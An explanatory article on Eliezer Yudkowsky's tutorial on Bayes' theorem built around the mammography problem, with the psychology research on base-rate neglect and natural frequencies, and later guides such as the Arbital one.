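# Yudkowsky's "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem" and the mammography problem

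## What is the mammography problem, and how well do people solve it?

Bayes' theorem, or Bayes' rule, is a formula for the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. It calculates this from how probable the hypothesis was before the observation and how likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published a long web tutorial on the theorem, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem". It became a common first text in the rationalist community, a mostly online movement of people who want to reason better and who use probability theory as a guide. Yudkowsky built the tutorial around one question about breast-cancer screening that psychologists had already been putting to doctors and students for years.

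In the mammography problem, 1% of women who go for routine screening at age forty have breast cancer. A mammogram, the X-ray test for the disease, comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of the women who don't. A forty-year-old woman has just had a positive mammogram at a routine screening. How likely is it that she has breast cancer?

Many people, doctors included, answer somewhere between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 7.8%.

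The 1% is the base rate, meaning how common the disease is in the group. Here it also serves as the prior probability, the probability of cancer for this woman before anyone has seen her result. The 80% is the hit rate (doctors say sensitivity) and the 9.6% is the false-positive rate. The question asks for the posterior probability, which is the probability of cancer once the result is in. With a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' theorem reads:

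P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) ÷ [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

The part before the division sign is the share of all screened women who have cancer and test positive, which is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The part in square brackets is the share who test positive, with or without cancer, which is 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.096, or about 0.103. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.078.

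Counting people gives the same answer with less effort. The version in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, a study of diagrams for medical decisions, starts with 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 80 | 950 | 1,030 |
| Negative mammogram | 20 | 8,950 | 8,970 |
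| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

So 1,030 women have a positive result and 80 of them have cancer, which is 7.8%.

Someone who answers 80% has confused the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive with the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Of every 100 women with cancer, 80 test positive, but those 80 are among 1,030 women who test positive in total. The other 950 are false alarms, because healthy women vastly outnumber sick ones and even a modest error rate among them produces many positive results. Psychologists call the underlying mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by the evidence about it, here the mammogram, while giving too little weight to how common the condition is.

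### Where the question comes from

The mammography problem comes from Eddy (1982), *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, which studied how physicians use a mammogram when deciding whether to order a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample, for a woman with a breast mass that might be malignant. In the chapter's best-known result, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer between 70% and 80%. That figure is rough, because Eddy asked an informal sample of doctors. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, changed the patient to a forty-year-old at routine screening when they adapted the problem for their experiments.

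Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys had asked a simpler question in 1978, to 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The question doesn't give the hit rate, the share of people with the disease who test positive. But even if the test detects every case, the answer is only about 2%, because 1,000 people yield one true positive and about 50 false ones. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

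### Percentages against counts

By the 1990s many psychologists had concluded from results like these that the human mind doesn't reason by the rules of probability. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought the experiments couldn't show that, because people might be able to do Bayesian inference well but have been given the numbers in the wrong notation. A pocket calculator that can multiply will still produce garbage if it receives its numbers in the wrong notation.

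They proposed using natural frequencies instead, which are counts from a single population followed through the test. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 others. In their first study, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked on 15 problems, each in two versions a week apart. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right to the nearest whole percent and the student's written working showed a valid method. The share of answers that met this standard was 16% with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

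The written working also showed how people go wrong, and base-rate neglect was only part of it. Of the 433 answers to the standard probability versions, 69 were Bayesian. In 99, the student reported the hit rate or a number close to it. In another 30, the student subtracted the false-positive rate from the hit rate. This gives 70.4% in the mammography problem, so the doctors' favourite range of 70 to 80% may well reflect two different mistakes. In 39 more answers, the student only multiplied the base rate by the hit rate, which uses the base rate but leaves out the false positives.

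The second study tested whether it helps to describe groups of women instead of "the probability that a woman" has something. It used relative frequencies, which are percentages of a group: 1% of women have cancer, and 80% of women with cancer test positive. Yudkowsky's essay opens with this version. Fifteen students at the University of Konstanz did 72 tasks each, half with relative frequencies and half with probabilities. They gave Bayesian solutions to 60 of the 540 relative-frequency tasks and 66 of the 540 probability tasks. The sample was small, but the results show no sign that relative frequencies help.

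Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation is mostly arithmetical. Percentages like "80% of women with cancer" leave out the base rate, so the solver has to put it back by multiplying 1% by 80% and 99% by 9.6%, then adding and dividing. Natural frequencies already include the base rate, so the solver only has to calculate 8 ÷ (8 + 95). They illustrate this with an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her life. She needs to remember only how many had both the symptom and the disease (8) and how many had the symptom alone (95), not how common the disease is.

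Counts don't help if someone has rescaled them to equal-sized groups. *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999), a later reply to critics, gives an example with 1,000 women who have cancer and 1,000 who don't. With the false-positive rate rounded to 10%, 800 women in the first group and 100 in the second test positive. These whole numbers look just like natural frequencies, but anyone who treats them that way will get 800 out of 900, or 89%.

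The format mattered for doctors too. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave problems about four diagnostic tests to 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, who had an average of 14 years in the profession. They were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. On the mammography problem, the figures were 8% and 46%. Half the physicians saw each version, so about 2 of 24 were right with probabilities and 11 of 24 with natural frequencies. The sample is small, but a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, especially as it appeared on all four tests.

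### Why most people still get it wrong

Later research has confirmed the gain but lowered expectations of its size. The usual reference, a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, found average success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, a sixfold improvement that still leaves about three in four people with the wrong answer. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier stage of the same work, covered 90 effects from 30 papers and found that the advantage shrank when both versions came with diagrams.

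The averages cover very different groups. Medical students perform much like the Salzburg students. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage and colleagues, 2015) reports 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. The general public does far worse. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults. In the first, on a genetic test for diabetes, natural frequencies brought no gain, as 3.4% solved the probability version and 1.0% solved the natural-frequency version in its usual wording.

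The researchers then rewrote the text without changing the numbers. They tied each number clearly to its group, cut the conditional sentences, and introduced the false positives with a phrase like "In addition to those 95 people", which hints at the need to add. The success rate rose to 11.2%, and it reached 27.6% in a later experiment with the same kind of rewriting. But only 4.3% of people solved a clearly worded version with rescaled counts, compared with 22.7% for natural frequencies in equally clear prose. So the number format causes some of the difficulty, and reading comprehension seems to cause some too.

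In the diabetes experiment, 70 of the 198 people who saw natural frequencies in the usual wording gave the base rate itself as their answer, as if there had been no test. This error is the opposite of base-rate neglect, and it doesn't fit the standard account well.

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied what people do with the counts they are given. Their 180 participants were students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics. In 49% of the natural-frequency tasks, the student converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Only 9% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 61% of the attempts in which the student kept the counts. The researchers attributed the conversions to habit, because German schools drill students in probability calculations and people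 tend to stick with a method they know even when an easier one is available. That is plausible, but the students chose their own methods, so those who kept the counts may have succeeded more often because they understood the problem better to begin with.

Skill with numbers also matters. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped the highly numerate. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews this and similar work, and reports that numeracy, working memory and the habit of checking one's first answer all predict success in both formats. These findings somewhat weaken the original idea that counts suit the mind, since counts should then be most helpful to people who struggle with arithmetic.

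Researchers still disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued from evolution that, because people met events one at a time and kept a tally for most of human history, the mind's routines for learning from experience should work on tallies. Others went further and proposed that evolution had built mental mechanisms specifically for frequencies. A more modest rival account, called nested sets, holds that counts help because they show which group is inside which (the 8 women within the 10, and the 10 within the 1,000), and that anything else that shows this should help too.

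The effect of diagrams is good evidence for the nested-sets side. According to the 2017 meta-analysis, as Fenwick and colleagues report it, adding a visual aid raises success with probabilities from 4% to 26%, about as much as switching to natural frequencies does. Using both raises it to 47%. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point to a version of their problems that states the overlap directly in probabilities (10.3% of women test positive, and 0.8% test positive and have cancer). This makes the sets clear and leaves only a single division, yet only 28% of answers to such versions were Bayesian, compared with 50% when the same facts were given as counts. Whole numbers therefore seem to help in some way beyond making the sets clear.

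None of this does much to test the evolutionary claim. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derived their predictions from the number and kind of calculations each version requires, so those predictions would hold even if the mind had no evolved preference for tallies. Fenwick and colleagues side with neither camp and would rather study how the minority who succeed with percentages learned to do so, which is partly a question about training.

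### The problem and the clinic

Working clinicians also overestimate the chance of disease, at least in surveys. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary-care practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states about four common situations. For a healthy 45-year-old with a positive mammogram, the clinicians estimated a 50% chance of cancer, while the evidence supports less than 10%, according to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*. They also overestimated the probability of disease before any test. This error is separate from base-rate neglect, and Bayes' theorem alone won't correct it, because a doctor who starts from an inflated prior can do the calculation perfectly and still get an answer that is too high.

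The textbook problem's figures for the test are roughly realistic, but its 1% base rate is high for a woman of forty. US benchmark data for screening mammography show a hit rate of 86.9% and a false-positive rate of 11.1%. Radiologists call 11.6% of screens abnormal and detect 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, so about 4.4% of women with an abnormal result turn out to have cancer. For women in their forties, American registry data from 1985 to 1997 show 2.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations among those with no family history of the disease and 4.7 among those with one. Changing only the base rate in the original problem, to 2.7 per 1,000, lowers the answer from 7.8% to 2.2%. This is still a simplification, because the hit rate varies with age. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that mammography misses a larger share of cancers in younger women, who also have fewer of them.

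A fair objection is that doctors never face this question. Nobody diagnoses breast cancer from a mammogram alone. Guidelines set out the steps from a suspicious screening result towards a biopsy, and a doctor can follow them for a whole career without needing the probability of cancer given a positive mammogram. This probably explains why competent physicians do so badly on the problem. It is a weaker reason for ignoring the answer, because somebody has to decide what the guidelines should recommend. Eddy's chapter was about whether to do the biopsy. A biopsy costs money and sometimes goes wrong, and for a young woman with a very low prior, the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram might still be too low to justify one.

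Doctors and counsellors also have to explain results to individual patients, and a guideline can't do that for them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a counsellor, typical of the 20 they studied, who told a low-risk man that about 0.1% of men like him have HIV and that the test is 99.9% accurate for both infected and uninfected people. When the man asked how likely he would be to have the virus if he tested positive, the counsellor said 99.9%. The right answer was about 50%, because out of 1,000 such men, one has HIV and tests positive, and about one of the other 999 tests positive by mistake.

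## How does Yudkowsky's essay teach Bayes' theorem?

The counsellor could have found the right answer by imagining 1,000 men and counting. Yudkowsky's tutorial teaches this method at length. He published it in 2003 and last updated it in June 2006. In those years he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

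In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky complained that the explanations already online were too abstract, and promised one that would use "all the human ways of grasping numbers". The essay relies mainly on two of these, the natural frequencies of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage and spatial diagrams. For the diagrams, Christian Rovner wrote Java applets, small programs that ran inside the web page, which drew a population as a bar and let the reader drag its dividing lines. The essay also had calculator boxes. The first few held a placeholder sum, but later ones already contained the working, such as 80 / [80 + (9900 * 0.000001)], so a reader who got stuck could look at it and press the button.

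The formula comes very late, after nearly all the exercises. Yudkowsky had tried showing it at the start, but in his experience this gave people more to keep track of. They were already following the numbers of sick women and positive tests, and they also had to remember whether P(X|A) or P(A|X) goes on top. This is a teacher's impression rather than an experimental result, but it fits what Weber, Binder and Krauss later saw in Regensburg, where students who turned counts back into probabilities mostly failed.

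### Changing one number at a time

In the full version of the essay, headed *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), Yudkowsky presents the mammography problem and the count of 10,000 women, then goes through the inputs one by one.

The essay first varies the base rate. In one example, only one woman in a million has breast cancer, and the test catches 8 cases in 10 and gives a false alarm to 1 healthy woman in 10. A positive result then raises the probability of cancer from one in a million to about one in 125,000, which Yudkowsky rounds to one in 100,000. In another example, all but one woman in a million have cancer. Anyone who thinks a positive result means an 80% chance of cancer would have to accept that testing positive lowered the woman's chance from 99.9999% to 80%. This may be the essay's most persuasive argument against the usual wrong answer, because it needs no arithmetic.

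For the other two inputs Yudkowsky invents tests. "Mammography+" catches the same 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm to only one healthy woman in a million. "Mammography\*" comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 80% of women without. "Mammography@" comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy women and practically never for sick ones. With a base rate of 1%, they work out like this:

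| Test | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Cancer after a positive | Cancer after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 80% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0.22% |
| Mammography+ | 80% | 0.0001% | 99.988% | 0.20% |
| Mammography\* | 80% | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Mammography@ | 0% | 9.6% | 0% | 1.1% |

Mammography+ has the same hit rate as the ordinary test, but fewer healthy women test positive. This accounts for the entire rise in the probability of cancer after a positive result, from 7.8% to near certainty. Yudkowsky later generalizes that evidence is strong when it would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false. A high hit rate doesn't make a positive result strong evidence unless healthy women very rarely test positive.

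Mammography\* is useless because it comes out positive at the same rate, M, for women with and without cancer. If the prior probability of cancer is P, the posterior after a positive result is PM ÷ [PM + (1 − P)M]. The M cancels, leaving P. A coin flip would be just as uninformative, and so would Yudkowsky's other example, adding 2 and 2 and checking whether the answer is 4. That "test" has a perfect hit rate because it comes out positive for every woman with cancer, but it also comes out positive for everyone else.

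A positive result on mammography@ is evidence of health, so a doctor should congratulate a woman who gets one. This shows that the word "positive" is only a label, and that what a result means depends on how often women with and without cancer test positive. Because a positive result counts against cancer, a negative one must count slightly towards it, and it raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

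### Eggs, pearls and a sliding probability

Yudkowsky then gives a non-medical example, a barrel of plastic eggs in which 40% contain pearls and the rest are empty. Of the eggs with pearls, 30% are painted blue, as are 10% of the empty ones. He asks for the chance that a blue egg contains a pearl. Blue eggs with pearls make up 12% of the barrel (30% of 40%), and blue empty eggs make up 6% (10% of 60%). So 18% of the eggs are blue, and the chance that a blue egg contains a pearl is 12 ÷ 18, or about 67%.

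Yudkowsky guesses that most untrained people would either say 30% or subtract one rate from the other and say 20%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students made both mistakes. They also multiplied the base rate by the hit rate and stopped there, a mistake Yudkowsky doesn't mention, which would give 12% for the eggs.

Yudkowsky suggested doing this problem in one's head. One reader who commented on *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an abridged version without the applets, couldn't do it even on paper and thought Yudkowsky had greatly overestimated most people's mental arithmetic. Another reader noticed that the first egg problem never says that every egg is either red or blue. That is true, but the omission doesn't affect the answer, since the question is only about blue eggs, and the later egg problems supply the missing information.

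Yudkowsky's most frequent image is of evidence that "slides" a probability along a line. Finding that an egg is blue pushes the 40% upwards rather than replacing it with some other number. He chose the image because of research on number sense, which he takes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. People with damage to part of the left parietal cortex can lose their sense of whether 5 is less than 8 but still be able to read and write, and the parietal cortex also handles where things are in space. Yudkowsky therefore hoped that a spatial picture would make Bayesian reasoning feel natural, but he reported no test of this.

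The image of sliding shows which way evidence moves a probability, but not how far. The same blue paint raises a probability of 10% to 25%, 40% to 67%, and 80% to 92%, which are increases of 15, 27 and 12 points. The image doesn't explain why the middle increase is the largest.

A second picture, made of two bars, works better. The top bar is the whole barrel, with pearl eggs on the left and empty eggs on the right. The bottom bar is only the blue eggs, and it's shorter because the left part has shrunk from 40 to 12 and the right part from 60 to 6. The answer is the left part's share of the bottom bar, 12 out of 18. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had already recorded one of their participants inventing almost the same drawing. Working on a problem about German measles in pregnancy, he drew a beam, cut off a piece for the base rate, cut each of the two pieces down by its own rate, and compared what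 was left. He had never learned Bayes' theorem, so it seems that people can find the diagram for themselves.

### Why a test can't be expected to change your mind

Before a woman has a mammogram, nobody knows whether the result will raise or lower her probability of having breast cancer. But the average of the two possible revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the probability she starts with. Yudkowsky calls this the "Law of Conservation of Probability" and says that the name isn't standard but the rule is exact.

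In the mammography problem, 10.3% of women test positive and their probability goes up to 7.8%. The other 89.7% test negative and theirs goes down to 0.22%. So:

7.8% × 10.3% + 0.22% × 89.7% = 0.8% + 0.2% = 1%

The first product is the proportion of women who have cancer and test positive (80 in 10,000), and the second is the proportion who have cancer and test negative (20 in 10,000), so their sum is the proportion who have cancer. So if one result would be strong evidence but is rare, the other must be common and weak evidence in the opposite direction. It also follows that both possible results of a test can't count in favour of the same belief, a point Yudkowsky later uses in his argument about science.

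Yudkowsky shows that the sixteen probabilities one can write down about a test and a disease contain only three independent facts, so any three independent ones should be enough to work out the rest. The essay's hardest exercise applies this to a barrel of red and blue eggs. 40% of the eggs are blue, 5/13 of the eggs with pearls are blue, and 20% of all the eggs are both red and empty. The reader has to find the chance that a blue egg has a pearl. Yudkowsky gives no solution, and jokes that he needed a programming language to find it. Red eggs are 60% of the barrel, so 40% of all the eggs are red with pearls. These are 8/13 of the eggs with pearls, so 65% of all the eggs have pearls. Subtracting the red ones leaves 25% of all the eggs that are blue with pearls, and 25 ÷ 40 gives a 62.5% chance that a blue egg has a pearl.

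### Likelihood ratios and odds

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, which for the mammogram is 80 ÷ 9.6, or 8.33. It determines how much a positive result changes the odds of cancer. Yudkowsky shows that it doesn't determine the effect of a negative result by comparing the mammogram with a test that has a hit rate of 8% and a false-positive rate of 0.96%. The ratio is still 8.33, and a positive result still means a 7.8% chance of cancer. But the second test misses 92 of every 100 cancers, so a negative result lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.93%, while a negative mammogram lowers it to 0.22%.

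In this passage Yudkowsky once mistakenly describes the likelihood ratio as the *number* of true positives divided by the number of false positives. That ratio, 80 ÷ 950, already includes the base rate. His earlier definition is correct, and the abridged version keeps only that one.

Likelihood ratios are most useful when there is more than one test. Yudkowsky makes up a second one, the "Tams-Braylor Division Test", with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A woman who tests positive on both has a 60% chance of cancer, whichever test comes first. One way to calculate this is to use the 7.8% from the mammogram as the prior for the second test, but repeating that for each new test is tedious, and using odds is quicker.

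A probability of 1% means that for every woman with cancer there are 99 without, so the odds are 1:99. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, you multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. Bogomolny derives this in one line of algebra in *Bayesian Odds*. If you write out the theorem for each of two rival hypotheses and divide one by the other, the denominator is the same in both and cancels.

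Yudkowsky's example has three tests, with likelihood ratios of 25:3 (the mammogram), 18:1 (the Tams-Braylor) and 7:2. A woman tests positive on all of them:

1 × 25 × 18 × 7 : 99 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 3,150 : 594

Dividing 3,150 by the total of 3,744 converts the odds back to a probability of 84%. The odds form also explains the uneven slides in the egg problem, because blue paint multiplies the odds by three wherever they start.

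Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the tests' results are unrelated among women with cancer, and also among women without it. Yudkowsky passes over this assumption quickly. He calls the tests "independent", but tests that both detect cancer can't be independent in the whole population. If some harmless lump tends to cause false positives on two tests, the second positive is weaker evidence than its ratio implies, and 84% is too high. Yudkowsky does admit he knows of no real test that is independent of mammography.

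Yudkowsky then turns the multiplication into addition by measuring evidence in decibels, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed. The number of decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or likelihood ratio. Odds of 1:99 are about −20 decibels, and the three tests add 9, 13 and 5. The total is 7 decibels, or odds of about 5:1, which is 83%, one percentage point too low because of rounding. A commenter on the abridged version objected that the unit should be called the "deciban", but the arithmetic is the same.

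### The bag of poker chips

Yudkowsky's next problem involves two bags of 1,000 poker chips each. One has 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other has 300 red and 700 blue. A coin flip decides which bag you get, so the prior is 50% and neglecting the base rate can't cause an error. You draw 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and get 8 red and 4 blue. Yudkowsky asks how likely it is that you have the mostly red bag.

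Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so a red and a blue cancel out, and eight reds and four blues leave four extra reds. The odds are 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 2,401:81, which is about 30:1, or a probability of 97%. Ten reds and six blues would give the same answer, which is hard to believe at first because 8 out of 12 feels like better evidence than 10 out of 16.

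Yudkowsky writes that most people say 70% to 80%, and he credits the finding to a 1966 study by Phillips and Edwards. In that study, *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, they ran three experiments and found that people usually moved less far from their prior than Bayes' theorem prescribes. They called this conservatism. It didn't depend on the prior, and it was smaller when each piece of evidence was weaker.

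The poker chip example comes from *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1982), which estimates that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. The usual answers of 70% to 80% fit this estimate well. One red chip raises the probability from 50% to exactly 70%, and reaching 80% would take about 1.6 chips, so people treat four chips' worth of evidence as if it were between one and 1.6. Edwards thought the main reason was that people understand the evidence from each chip but can't combine it.

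The usual answer to both the mammogram problem and the chip problem is 70% to 80%, which is far too high for the first and far too low for the second. Yudkowsky doesn't comment on this, but psychologists have argued about it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recount that Edwards concluded people are roughly Bayesian but too cautious, and that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1972 that people are "not Bayesian at all". Learning only to pay more attention to base rates doesn't help a reader with the chips, whereas the odds form of Bayes' theorem works for both problems.

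### The formula arrives

Yudkowsky introduces the theorem through one more exercise, about a broken gizmo with a blocked hose. He asks the reader to solve it and then write down the calculation they used. Replacing the numbers in that calculation with letters gives Bayes' theorem. He says the essay has succeeded if the theorem now seems too obvious to be exciting.

He also explains why the formula uses the quantities it does. The hit rate describes how the machine responds to a tumour, so it should stay at about 80% even in a group where 10% of women have cancer, but the probability of cancer after a positive result would change a great deal. He adds that somebody should check that the hit rate stays the same before relying on it, since the machine might detect some cancers better than others. That caution is justified, because the hit rate varies with age.

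Yudkowsky lists dividing 80 by 950 instead of by 1,030 as a common mistake, and compares it to a small child looking at eight roses and two tulips and saying there are more roses than flowers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who called this the comparison shortcut, accepted it as a reasonable approximation when false positives greatly outnumber true ones. It gives 8.4% instead of 7.8% for the mammogram, but would give 12 ÷ 6, or 200%, for the eggs.

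### Do the figures about doctors hold up?

Yudkowsky writes that only around 15% of doctors get the mammography problem right, and insists that this is "a real number". He cites three works for it, but none of them quite supports it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 figure of 16% is for students in Salzburg. In the Harvard study, 11 out of 60 people (18%) answered correctly, but they included students as well as doctors and were given a different question. In Eddy's informal sample, at most 5 in 100 could have been right. The best figure for doctors is probably the 10% in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, from 1998, which covers four diagnostic tests together, so Yudkowsky's 15% is, if anything, too high. The programming blog Coding Horror repeats the 15% as fact in its post *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*.

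Yudkowsky also writes that 46% of doctors solve the problem when it is stated in natural frequencies. This is true, but the figure comes from the 1998 paper, which isn't in his bibliography. The 46% in the 1995 paper, which he does cite, is again for students.

A third claim looks wrong. Yudkowsky says doctors do "somewhat better" on a version that falls between the percentages and the natural frequencies, with every count rescaled to 1,000: 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 out of 1,000 women without cancer test positive. The 1995 paper contains no such test. Its closest comparison, between relative frequencies and probabilities, showed no gain, and Sirota and colleagues later found that people did much worse with rescaled counts than with natural frequencies. The idea of a halfway format may come from work by Leda Cosmides and John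 Tooby that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage mention. In that work, the benefit of counts fell by about half when the problem mixed counts with single-case probabilities, which is a different change from rescaling. Readers who trust Yudkowsky's claim may wrongly conclude that any whole numbers will help.

### The Bayesian Conspiracy

The essay is full of jokes. Boxes marked "Fun Fact!" describe the Bayesian Conspiracy, a secret society of scientists that controls grants, tenure and "the illicit traffic in grad students". At the end, the Reverend Bayes welcomes the reader as an initiate. A mock biography makes Thomas Bayes sound sinister, though nearly every fact in it is real. His theorem reached the Royal Society three years after his "supposed death", for instance, and he belonged to an "esoteric" sect called the Nonconformists, who were simply Protestants outside the Church of England.

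Many of the jokes help, because the essay is long and repetitive by design and they give the reader a rest between sums. Some also teach something. In one box, Yudkowsky gives a set of percentages for each of two barrels and asks which you would rather get "a blue pearl egg" from. It makes no difference, because you already know the egg contains a pearl. The conspiracy was also memorable enough for the programming blog to use it as a title.

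But the jokes promote membership in a group as well as the mathematics. Yudkowsky opens by telling readers that they aren't cool if they don't know Bayes, and promises "Soon you will be one of us." This is plainly a joke, but it's an odd way to introduce a method for judging claims on the evidence alone. It could put off a doctor or nurse who only wants to read a test result correctly.

The joke about priors is a bigger problem. In one box, the question "Where do priors originally come from?" gets the answer "Never ask that question." Critics of Bayesian methods have long asked where priors come from. Yudkowsky follows the joke with a serious paragraph, where he says that priors are true or false and that one can check them against reality, as a survey could check the figure of 1% of women with cancer. That works for a disease, where there is a population to count. He doesn't explain what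 to do when there isn't one, although he later applies the theorem to the chance that biological warfare will wipe out humanity.

The abridged version drops the mock biography and most of the conspiracy, but it also drops the three invented variants of the mammogram, the poker chips and the explanation of why the expected posterior equals the prior. It still uses this last rule by name when discussing the philosophy of science, so someone who reads only the short version first sees the rule as a premise, without an explanation.

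## What replaced the essay, and does such teaching work?

The abridged version became part of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected blog posts. He wrote most of them between 2006 and 2009, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published them in 2015 as a set of six books. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* comes between the third and fourth books, so anyone reading in order reaches it about halfway through. It introduced the rationalist writings mainly to people who found it on the web, where it had been available for three years before the Sequences began.

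Some cuts were presumably unavoidable, because a book can't run calculators and applets. But the editor also removed the imaginary world where all but one woman in a million have cancer, and a passage about the fear that a better test, mammography+, would prevent. For every woman with cancer who tests positive on an ordinary mammogram, about twelve healthy women do too, and mammography+ would spare nearly all of those healthy women the worry. The editor kept the doubtful figures about doctors and the claim that rescaled counts help.

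In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote a sequel, "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", about how to tell a good explanation from one that would fit any outcome. He wrote it for readers who already understood Bayes' theorem well and referred everyone else to the first essay.

Other writers tried to improve on Yudkowsky's essay. Kalid Azad, who runs the mathematics site BetterExplained, wrote a condensed version because the original was more than 15,000 words long. Luke Muehlhauser, later the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it went too fast for people who hadn't used algebra since school, so he wrote a gentler version, "An Intuitive Explanation of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem". These retellings show that the essay mattered to people who write explanations, but they don't show how many others read it or how many of those readers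 could solve the problems afterwards.

In a notice at the top of the full essay, *Bayes’ Theorem for the curious and bewildered*, Yudkowsky calls the page "obsoleted" by a much better guide on the website Arbital and urges people to read that instead. He also warns that some of the applets have stopped working, and links to an archived copy where most of them still run.

### The Arbital guide

Yudkowsky helped design Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and other technical subjects, and wrote its guide, *Bayes' rule*, with several other people. It begins with a question about what the reader wants. Readers get three pages for a basic understanding, eight if they also want to know why the rule matters, and twelve if they want everything. Those who read algebra easily and are in a hurry get a single page. Readers can change course with buttons marked "Say what?" and "Go faster".

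The essay gives every reader the same exercises in the same order. Azad found it too long and Muehlhauser found it too fast, so probably no single version would have suited them both.

In the guide's main example, 20% of patients have an invented disease, and a test strip turns black for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The reader has to work out how likely a patient is to be sick if their strip turns black.

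The guide first answers this with a frequency diagram, which uses the essay's method with smaller numbers. The diagram shows 100 patients sorted into groups. Twenty are sick, and 18 of their strips turn black. Of the 80 healthy patients, 24 have black strips. So 18 of the 42 patients with black strips, or 43%, are sick.

The next picture is a waterfall diagram. Two streams of water start at the top, one for sick patients and one for healthy patients, and the second is four times as wide as the first. On the way down, 90% of the first stream and 30% of the second reach a shared pool at the bottom, and the rest drains away. The question is how much of the pool came from the first stream. If only 45% and 15% got through, the pool would be half as full, but the mixture would be the same, because the first stream would still get through at three times the rate of the second. That is why the likelihood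 ratio is all you need from the test once you know that the strip is black. The essay's two bars contain the same information but show this less clearly.

The third page introduces the odds form. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds are 1:4. The likelihood ratio is 90:30, or 3:1, and multiplying gives 3:4. For every three sick patients with a black strip there are four healthy ones, so three in seven are sick, which is 43% again. Here is the same problem worked with the formula at the end of the essay and with the guide's odds:

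| Step | The essay's formula | The guide's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% sick, 80% healthy | 1:4 |
| What the test adds | 90% and 30% | 3:1 |
| Combining them | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 and 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 1 × 3 : 4 × 1 = 3:4 |
| Converting to a probability | 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24) = 43% | 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 43% |

Both columns end with a division, but the odds column has only small whole numbers, and you can stop at 3:4 if you don't need a probability.

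Yudkowsky's essay builds up to the formula and presents odds along the way as "a fun trick for simplifying the bookkeeping". The guide emphasizes odds over the formula. Of its three longer paths, only the twelve-page one includes the formula, on page eleven.

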